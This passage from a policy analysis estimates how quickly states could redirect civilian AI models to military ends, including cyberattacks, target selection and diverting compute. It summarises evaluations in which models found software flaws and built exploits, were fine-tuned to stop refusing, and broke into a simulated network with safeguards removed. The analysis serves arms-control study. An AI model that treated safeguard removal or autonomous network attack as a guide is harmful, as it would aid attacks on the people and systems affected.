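The output was also only a list of molecules, which nobody made or tested. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, treats the experiment as evidence of how easy the redirection was, not of how toxic the molecules were. To turn one into a weapon, someone would still have had to work out how to make it, produce it in quantity, confirm its predicted toxicity, and find a way to store and deliver it. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) points out that production methods for the traditional agents are known and partly published,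 so a state would find those easier to use than anything new. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a reply to the experiment, called the prospect of AI-designed agents an "unreasonable spectre", given how many agents already exist.

The experiment is good evidence that an owner can redirect a model within hours. The objection to civilian declarations also depends on the claim that little work remains afterwards, and the experiment provides no evidence for that.

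### New instructions

MegaSyn did only one job, so reversing its goal took a programmer, but the owner of a general-purpose model can often change its job by writing a paragraph of new instructions. The weights, surrounding software and hardware stay the same, and the only cost is running the model. Hickey illustrates this with a customer-support model that moves to intelligence analysis and a medical model that moves to sorting battlefield casualties, but gives no timings or tests of how well either model would do its second job.

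The American developer Anthropic has published something closer to a measurement of how long redirection takes. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be, ran the program to check and wrote a report. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and the next morning they found a complete, working exploit (a method of using a flaw to attack a system).

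The engineers spent minutes on this, and the model did the rest overnight. The price depends on how many attempts the search needs. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws, including one 27 years old. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn against quoting that as the price, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

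New instructions can't give a model a skill it lacks. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, but when the researchers asked it to turn them into exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. An owner could have redirected Opus 4.6 to this task as quickly as Mythos Preview, but would have got very few working exploits.

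Who gives the instructions also matters. A customer has to get past the developer's safeguards, which have become harder to beat. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve of these requests still gets through, though OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) describes the models' cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

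These barriers do little to stop a government that holds the weights or can give orders to the company that does. The same system card describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, so a rival may not be able to infer from the product named in a declaration what its owner can do with the underlying weights.

A government without a leading domestic AI company can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek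 V4-Pro got less far into the network. The institute cautions that the gap does not show whether open models will match the larger jump that Mythos Preview made. If they do, almost any state could be in the same position as a developer within a year.

### Further training

If the model lacks a skill, fine-tuning can teach it. Fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps most of what the model already knows, and it is mainly available to those who hold the weights. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but then the developer runs the training and can inspect the data.

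The most informative test of how much further training adds came from OpenAI in 2025, shortly before it published the weights of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. A state with an AI industry would be at least as well equipped. They trained the model with OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked.

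The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, and it lost little of its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions from several sources, and many scores rose substantially. Part of the rise came from the model no longer refusing to answer. On one set of long-form questions, the published model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained model scored higher than the human experts. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one test and lower on the others.

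The researchers trained the model for cyberattacks on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. Its scores on professional-level challenges kept out of the training rose slightly, but within the margin of error. They also tested the original model, the retrained one and o3 on five simulated networks, and none of the three got through any network without hints.

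Wallace and colleagues explain the difference convincingly. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly because it mismanaged its time, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on approaches that were working. These weaknesses affect any long task, not just security work, and the model had already been trained extensively on long tasks before the experiment began.

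OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that even this training had not brought the model to OpenAI's "High" level of risk in either field. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model. The researchers list reasons why a determined attacker might do better: their training sets were small, they had no examples of real attacks on previously unknown flaws, and the software around the model was basic. The study therefore gives a fair idea of what a well-funded team can add with the data it already has, but not an upper limit.

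The attacker's budget also allows a rough estimate of time. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour, a million dollars buys 400,000 chip-hours, which is about 17 days on 1,000 chips, or under two days on 10,000 if the work divides perfectly, which it rarely does. Nine million dollars' worth of training would take five months on the smaller cluster and about 15 days on the larger. The budget is assumed and the price is invented, but they suggest that serious further training takes days or weeks for a state with a large data centre, and longer for one without. Smaller jobs, such as teaching a model the format of a particular report, can take hours.

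A developer that keeps training its own model may get more for its effort. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an article on the news site Yellow, reports that the AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. The newer version completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version tested in April. With so few attempts, chance could easily produce that difference. The newer version also got through a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of a real gain because no earlier model had done it. It is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from further training on security.

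Training also requires examples of the task. Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to find because people publish them for fun. Recordings of an enemy's radar, or past decisions about which targets to strike and why, exist only if an armed force has kept them, and someone has to sort and label them before a model can learn from them. More computing power doesn't shorten that work much.

### New software around the model

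Changing the scaffolding does not change the weights. Both customers and holders of the weights can do it, since customers routinely build their own software around models they rent. How long this takes is harder to estimate, because scaffolding ranges from a short script to a large engineering project.

Mythos Preview needed very little new software to search for flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran it inside Claude Code, the tool that Anthropic sells to programmers. They had the model rank each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, set many copies to work on different files at once, and asked a final copy to discard the trivial findings. A competent programmer could probably arrange this in a day or two. The civilian scaffolding was already good enough for finding flaws because programmers use it to read code, run it and try again. In other cases,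 Anthropic's researchers built special scaffolds that let the model turn flaws into exploits without human help.

Wallace and colleagues measured how much scaffolding improved one model, gpt-oss. At each step, the software had gpt-oss generate several possible next moves and choose the best, which brought only a minor improvement. Neither this nor the other methods they tried, which included training on another model's successful solutions, added more than four percentage points. They acknowledge that earlier research found larger benefits from more elaborate scaffolds, which keep track of progress and delegate parts of the job to other copies of the model. The four-point figure therefore reflects a quick effort on one model in 2025, and a longer effort might have added more.

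Replacing the model has made a much bigger difference. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models on hacking tasks, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The tests differ from those in the gpt-oss study, so this 23-point difference is not strictly comparable with the four-point difference there, but the gap is large enough to suggest that, for a state seeking a military capability, the model matters more than the software around it.

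Better models also need less of this software from their owners. The AI Security Institute saw GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra build and repair their own tools during its tests, which it had not seen before in tests of this kind, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). If a model can write the scanner it needs, its owner doesn't have to have one written before redirecting it.

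Scaffolding can't make up for a model that loses track of a long task, and it can't create access that the owner doesn't have. A program for querying a database of radar tracks is useless until someone connects it to the database and gives it permission to read it.

### Case A: from writing software to attacking networks

How long the redirection takes in case A depends on whether a good coding model is already a good attacker.

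Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests that a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks depends mostly on its general skill. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train the model to have its security skills, which emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. This is one developer's account of its own product, and it doesn't rule out that the training data contained a good deal about security. But the gpt-oss result fits it well, since 264 practice exercises added little to a model that lacked the general skill.

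The clearest evidence of how capable such models have become is in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. The institute's earlier ranges contained weaknesses planted for the attacker to find. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find and use an attack path by itself in a network that nobody had deliberately weakened. The institute built it with the security company SpecterOps over five months, following many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies, and Britain's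 National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

The times and costs below are those that Constantin gives from the institute's technical report.

| Model | Runs that compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped during any of them.

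These figures measure the length of the attack, not the repurposing latency. GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model, and OpenAI had not built a separate version for breaking into networks. The testers used a version without its cyber safeguards, gave it a goal and let it run. An owner who can do the same can redirect the model in a few minutes, and the attack then takes most of a day.

The conditions were easier than in a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the safeguards were off, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. It concludes that the result doesn't mean a user of the public version could break into a real company. That is right, but a government that holds the weights would also be working without the safeguards. The missing defenders and the head start matter much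 more for case A, because they leave open whether the redirected model would succeed against a guarded network. They have little bearing on how quickly a state could redirect it.

A model like this may not need redirecting at all. OpenAI defines "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". By that definition, the owner of a Critical model only has to supply the goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and the AI Security Institute said that its results supported the rating for both Astra models.

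Even the goal may not have to change until very late. Looking for flaws in software is ordinary civilian work, and Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and software maintainers so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. In April 2026, the maintainers had fully repaired less than 1% of the flaws the model had found, because people had to check and report each one. A state could declare such a programme, describe it truthfully, and end up with a long list of unrepaired flaws in software that its rivals use. To attack, it would have to redirect the list, but the model could continue the declared work.

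Mythos Preview cannot turn every flaw it finds into control of a machine. The 27-year-old flaw it found in OpenBSD only lets an attacker crash a machine, and it could not build a working exploit for another flaw it found in the software that separates customers on a shared server. But *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into partial exploits and combine these into a complete attack. That ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the release.

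### When redirection takes time

If a state holds the weights of a leading model, the time it needs to redirect the model depends on what the new task requires. The table's estimate for new tools is a judgement, and its other estimates follow from the tests and calculations above.

| What the new task requires | Likely repurposing latency |
|---|---|
| Only a skill the model already has | Minutes |
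| Tools the model is not yet connected to | Hours to weeks, depending on the tools |
| Practice on data the state already holds | Days to months |
| Data the state does not yet hold | However long it takes to collect the data |
| A general skill the model lacks | Until a stronger model is available |

When a model lacks the general skill, the wait for a stronger one can be short. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-step attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* noted that it could not do so reliably on hardened networks. By November, another company's model had compromised the hardened Zero Energy network in twelve out of twelve attempts. The institute also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80%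 of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Models that spring then exceeded the newer trend.

A state whose coding model can't attack networks could spend millions of dollars on special training with an uncertain result, or wait for an upgrade that it would have bought for its programmers anyway. Waiting breaks no commitment about use, and the model may already have the skill by the time the state decides to use it for attacks, so the delay in gaining that skill would come before the decision rather than after it. A rival that reads only declarations of use would miss the change, because the state would declare a coding model both before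 and after the upgrade.

Missing data is a longer-lasting obstacle, though it matters less in case A than elsewhere. On Zero Energy, the models learned what they needed by exploring the network they were attacking. In case B, the office assistant turned military planner can't find an enemy's air defences by trial and error. Within minutes it can take on the new role, write orders in the correct format and reason sensibly about the information it gets. But without intelligence reports it has no targets to choose from, so by the definition of repurposing latency it is not yet doing the job.

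The other reason for delay is reliability, which people who say "within hours" usually leave out. A model that can perform a task once may not perform it dependably. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10, as Mythos Preview first did on The Last Ones. If the attempts are independent, five of them give an 83% chance of at least one success. That is enough for searching software on one's own machines, where failures cost only money, but on a live network each failed attempt may alert the defenders. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level challenges, and thought so many tries would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay unseen.

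A careful government would therefore rehearse first, and the AI Security Institute's work suggests how long that takes. Building the test network took five months, while the twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, from 10 to 13 November. All twelve runs succeeded, which is strong evidence of reliability but doesn't prove that success is nearly certain, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still manage twelve in a row about once in twenty tries. The runs also all used the same network, which had no defenders.

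A state can build a practice network long before it decides to attack anyone, and can truthfully call it defensive, since companies and governments use such networks to train their security staff. In case A, the repurposing latency is minutes for a state that accepts the risk of failure, under a week for one that rehearses on a network it already has, and about five months for one that has to build the network first.

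## Timing the step from a redirected model to military service

The usual reply to the objection is that a model is only one part of a military capability. An AI office assistant may draft a strike plan within minutes of getting new instructions, but it still lacks data on where the enemy's radars are, it doesn't run on any military network, and no officer has learned when to distrust it. If the remaining work takes months, a rival has that long to notice and respond, however quickly the owner redirected the model. This reply contradicts premise 4 of the objection, that a redirected model needs little further work to be militarily useful.

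Most of the evidence comes from the United States. In 2026, during a war, the Defense Department removed one company's model from its classified systems and installed others. The press followed the change closely, so outsiders can roughly date steps that armed forces normally keep secret.

### The work that remains

For a commercial model, the first step is a contract. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and concluded that American contract law and procurement rules were among the biggest obstacles to military use of commercial AI, even though the companies saw the Defense Department as an attractive customer. A government that holds the weights can skip this step. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues this for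 openly published models, which no supplier can take back.

The model then needs a secure network to run on. Armed forces keep secret information on networks separate from the public internet, and in the United States a security official must grant an "authorization to operate" before new software can run on them. Joe Saunders, who heads the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in a report carried by Air Force Times that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor in the report expected recertifying systems that run on Anthropic's products to take months. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

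A model on the right network still needs permission to read the data there, and different offices control different data. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave every part of the department 30 days to hand over catalogues of its data, and seven days to justify refusing a request from the department's AI office. These deadlines were targets and don't measure how long the work took.

Someone also has to connect the model to sensors and command systems. The American forces do much of this through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. According to *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, a news report from shortly before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, operators changing models would have to reconfigure the data they feed in, work out again how to share data with the intelligence agencies in real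 time, and check that the new model behaved as expected. The report's sources thought it could take three months or longer, including testing, to get an equally powerful tool back onto the classified networks.

Training is harder to time. Scientific American describes operators who had learned Claude's weaknesses by trial and error over months of use. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Doctrine, the agreed way forces fight, probably takes longest. Hegseth told each service chief and senior commander to appoint someone within 30 days to develop AI and fighting methods together. He also asked for quarterly progress reports, so he evidently didn't expect the work to be finished within a few weeks.

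*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the 10 to 20 years that European governments have taken to acquire military platforms with the hours in which developers can update an AI model. Even the European Union's new fund for fielding technology quickly, which aims to award grants within four months, allows one to three years for the technology to reach the armed forces.

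Case A, the coding model used to attack networks, avoids most of this. The attackers can run the model on ordinary commercial machines, and much of the data comes from the network under attack. They also need a target, a way in and an order to proceed, but an existing military hacking unit could have all of these before the decision. Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on Case B.

### The 30-day target

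In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Hegseth called for the newest commercial models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). He made this a primary criterion for buying models because, he said, the armed forces could not work with models that were months or years old.

The rest of the memorandum is largely about removing the delays described above. Hegseth ordered programme managers to buy systems with replaceable components and published interfaces, so that another company can change one part without the main contractor's help. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law. He wanted offices to accept each other's security approvals, and he listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. Within 180 days, new AI contracts were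 to allow "any lawful use", so that a supplier could not later object to a military application. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment".

The department started with little capacity to use advanced AI. In November 2025, Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the country had little ability to use the most powerful models for a broad range of important defence needs. They mainly blamed a lack of computing infrastructure and slow procurement.

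At least one deployment since then has taken much longer than 30 days. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* discusses Hegseth's plan, announced in January, to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Grok and ChatGPT did not come online on GenAI.mil, the department's general chat platform, until around the end of August, more than seven months after the announcement. Other parts of the department may have had the models sooner.

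Access to a model didn't make staff as productive as civilian users either. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents (programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps), connect other software to the model or use it inside an email inbox. This is one anonymous user's impression, but it fits the general argument because the official had a model and lacked the software around it.

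### Seven months to replace Claude

In late 2024, Claude became the first commercial model to clear the department's security requirements for classified work, and Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Reuters reported that American forces were using Claude to support operations when the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Claude therefore went from first approval to use in a war in at most about 16 months. The step may have taken much less time, since the model could have been ready before the war began.

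By then the department had fallen out with its supplier, Anthropic, which wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department refused. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reported that on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day. He gave it six months to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

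Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks, but the work went much more slowly. In mid-March the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) still described the department as testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

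On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the move was about 90% complete. He said the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. By 5 October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report that Prensa Libre carried in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The South Korean site iNews24, summarising the same report, gave the end of August as the original deadline and attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

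So the whole replacement took a little over seven months. Maven, the main American targeting software, matters more for case B, but its dates are less exact. If Stanley was right, the move could not have started before mid-April, and "months ago" in September suggests that it was over by about July. That would mean Maven's model was replaced roughly two to four and a half months after the order.

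Engineering took some of that time. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that many of its prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Developers elsewhere in the department stood to lose agents they had made for searching large amounts of data. Some staff went back to searching the data by hand in Excel.

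Some of the delay, however, was due to reluctance. Officials and contractors told Reuters that colleagues were deliberately going slowly because they liked Claude and expected the two sides to settle. The dispute stayed open long enough to encourage them. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court ruled only in September, and Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026) reports that a group of former officials asked the court to reconsider the following month. The department also had a working model throughout, which it was using to fight a war. A government preparing a surprise would have more reason to hurry and could pick staff who agreed with the plan. Seven months is therefore a fair measure of how long a large, divided bureaucracy takes, but a poor guide to the minimum.

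### Chinese papers, tenders and systems in service

Public evidence about China is thinner and easy to overread, because research papers and purchase notices can look like proof of working systems.

In November 2024 Reuters reported on a Chinese paper from that June by six researchers, some of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the armed forces' main research body. They had taken a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, whose weights Meta publishes, and fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogues, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. The result was ChatBIT, a tool meant to help process intelligence and support operational decisions. The researchers said it outperformed models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone had put it into service. The paper is good evidence that military researchers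 can adapt a civilian model, but it gives a rival no basis for estimating how long fielding one would take.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and in February the state arms manufacturer Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology. In June an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and related defence organisations. In October Reuters reported that a dozen tenders from PLA units had mentioned DeepSeek that year. A tender shows what a unit wants to buy, but not whether a supplier delivered it, whether it worked or whether commanders rely on it.

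The clearest example of a system in service is a medical one. In March 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a PLA hospital had installed a version of R1 to help its doctors, about two months after the model's release. Although this is not a weapon, it suggests that part of the PLA can get a new model running on its own computers in weeks when the task is modest and the data are already there.

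Generous and colleagues write that AI companies and the PLA are already tightly integrated. If so, fielding times in China may be shorter than in the United States. But they make this claim about integration in a single sentence, while arguing for closer ties between American companies and the national laboratories, and public papers and tenders can't confirm it.

### Doing the work in advance

People who think the time needed to field a model preserves warning can cite nearly all the evidence above. Certification takes a year or more, replacing the model in one targeting platform took months, and a department under orders to move fast missed its own deadline. Hickey's list of conversion costs supports the same view in general terms.

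Their opponents reply that a state can do most of this before it breaks any promise. It can build the data connections, get the approvals and train the staff with a weaker model, or for a declared civilian purpose, and then install a better model at the last moment. The IAEA's conversion times similarly assume that a state has everything except the material. Hegseth's demand for replaceable components is in effect an order to prepare in this way, although he made it openly and his aim was to keep up with commercial progress. A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", and the magazine reported that a swap on a classified network would take minutes.

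The two claims are compatible because they are about different starting points. Swapping the model takes minutes if everything around it can stay the same. On Maven, the workflows had to change because they were built around one company's model, and the replacements had to pass their own security reviews. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and the department now uses several. The next swap should therefore be faster, at least between models already approved.

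How far a state can prepare under a civilian declaration depends on the wording. If the state promises that its armed forces will not use a particular commercial assistant, they can still build a complete planning system around an older or openly published model without breaking the promise, then swap in the assistant later. If the state instead promises that no AI system will select targets, the same preparation is much harder to describe as innocent.

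Purely civilian preparation covers less of the work. An emergency service that uses AI to combine maps, satellite images and vehicle positions needs much of the software that a military staff would need, and its planners learn similar skills. But it has no access to intelligence on enemy forces, and its staff don't learn to judge targets. A state that has prepared only in civilian agencies would still have to train officers to use the model and connect it to secret data.

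Staff who have learned to give a mediocre model small, closely supervised jobs also won't immediately know what to hand to a much better one. American experience suggests that people adapt fairly quickly, though the evidence is partisan on both sides. In the spring, a contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both.

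A harder problem for the first position is that much of fielding time is spent waiting for permission. Centrifuges need months to enrich uranium whatever the government decides, but a government can suspend its own rule requiring an 18-month certification. Hegseth's board can waive many such rules in peacetime. A government can't waive the engineering and the learning, and skipping the tests is risky, since a model that misreads its data may send missiles to the wrong place. A cautious government will want those tests, but one that expects to lose a war without a surprise attack may skip them.

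### Case B: from office assistant to target selection

In case B, new instructions take minutes, so nearly all of the breakout time is fielding time. (Connecting the model to intelligence data belongs to both stages on a strict reading of the definitions. It counts here as part of fielding, and only once.)

Military planning staffs read large numbers of reports, compare them and write documents, which is similar to the work a general-purpose model does for civilians. Kahn described Claude's role in the classified systems as more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software, summarised information and had no connection to weapons. Yet Reuters lists targeting weapons and planning operations among the tasks for which the American military uses AI tools. A model can propose a list of targets with reasons, an officer can approve it, and existing systems can pass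 the orders on. Fielding the model this way doesn't require connecting it to a weapon, which is one of the slowest and most conspicuous steps that people tend to include in fielding.

What remains depends on what the armed forces have already installed.

| What the armed forces already have | Work left | Likely fielding time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model on their secure networks | Approval, installation, data, software, tests, training | 12–18 months or more under normal rules; perhaps 3–6 months if the government waives them |
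| Another company's model in working targeting software | New approval, rebuilt workflows, tests | About 2–5 months |
| An earlier version of the same model, or software designed for swapping | Installation and tests | Hours to 30 days |

The middle row is based on Maven and is the best supported. In the first row, the longer estimate comes from one contractor. The shorter one is a judgement that takes the three months insiders expected a replacement to need and adds time to build connections that don't yet exist. The last row is based on a target and an insider's remark about how easy the swap is. No armed force has publicly shown that it can put a new model into targeting work within 30 days, but the engineering doesn't seem to rule it out. If the state also wants to fine-tune the model on its own records of past targeting decisions, it can do so alongside the other work.

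A state in the last row has a breakout time of a month at most, and possibly a day or two if it skips the tests. The civilian assistant may look the same in all three rows. An analyst estimating breakout time therefore has to find out what already runs on the military networks, which a declaration about civilian use doesn't cover.

The adoption record so far supports the reply for states that start with little or nothing on their secure networks, but not for the United States, which has several commercial models in classified service and wants to change them monthly. The question is open for China. The tenders suggest that its military is trying to reach the same position, but they don't show how close it is.

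### Small models built for one task

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that large general-purpose models are often not what matters, though both positions assume they are. They criticise the American policy of judging an AI system's danger by the computing power used to train it, which directs attention to large language models, the kind behind chat assistants. They argue that an adversary can get militarily useful AI from much smaller systems trained on specialised data for a single task.

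Their main example is Ukraine, whose forces widely use models with millions of parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). These models are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models and run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer with roughly a fourteenth of the computing power of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. The other example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to identify the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

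Neither example shows that small systems matter more than large ones overall. Zhousidun is a dataset, and nobody has shown that a weapon uses a model trained on it. Small models can recognise a vehicle in a camera image or keep a drone on course, but they can't read a thousand intelligence reports and propose a plan. Still, Sofia and colleagues credit AI navigation with substantial improvements in how well drones perform their missions, and point out that in Ukraine rapid software changes can affect battlefield results within months. For a country worried about its destroyers, a good detector in a missile may well be more dangerous than a good planning assistant at headquarters.

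A state could truthfully declare every use of its large models, abide by that declaration for years, and meanwhile equip thousands of drones with small models that the declaration never covered. These small models need no redirection because their makers designed them for war. The time needed to field them depends on how fast factories can produce the drones and missiles that carry them.

By the same argument, a broken declaration is less alarming. If the outcome of much of the fighting depends on small models, a state gains less by secretly turning its office assistant into a planner, and its rival loses less by learning of it late. How much less depends on the task. Gupta and Reddie include cyber operations among the uses that limits on computing power fail to catch, but only months earlier, much weaker models could not compromise the networks that GPT-6.2 Astra did. In case A, the large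 model itself provides the capability. In case B, it makes a headquarters faster and perhaps better at choosing targets, but the outcome still depends on the missiles, the drones and the small models inside them.

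## Timing the diversion of computing power to a stronger model

In case C, unlike in the other two, the state doesn't yet have the model it wants. Its data centres serve civilian customers, as declared, and training a stronger model on them takes up most of the breakout time.

A long training run could give warning to a rival, as the months needed for enrichment did under the Iran deal. But a declaration of civilian use doesn't stop a state from adding chips to its data centres, and more chips make the run shorter.

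### Three jobs for the same chips

A data-centre chip can serve customers, run a finished model on some other task, or help train a new model. According to a securities filing that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX, whose AI division develops Grok, was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site in May 2026. It had also agreed to rent capacity at Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, but a government that can give the owner orders would not have to wait that long.

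An operator can quickly move machines from serving customers to another task for the same model by sending the machines the new work instead of customers' requests. Each copy of the model runs independently, so slow connections between machines hardly matter. Memory usually limits the number of copies, since the chips have to hold the model's weights and a record of every task in progress.

Training a model requires faster connections between chips than running one, because thousands of chips adjust a single set of weights and must keep exchanging results. It also requires more memory, because the chips store extra numbers for each weight while calculating how to change it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what two Chinese developers spent on training. They assumed that Nvidia's H800 chip does less useful work than its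 H100, despite having the same peak speed, because the H800 has slower memory and connections. Chips in many small sites near customers may therefore add little to a large training run, while a site like Colossus II can both train and run models.

The state also needs training data and people who have managed large training runs. A developer that stopped training under an agreement would still have both, at least for a few years, but a company that only runs other people's models may have neither. Developers also don't control all the computing capacity that runs their models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own customers, and that developers may be unable to move such capacity to research. This capacity accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. A government with authority over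 the cloud companies could order them to move it.

### How developers divide their computing power

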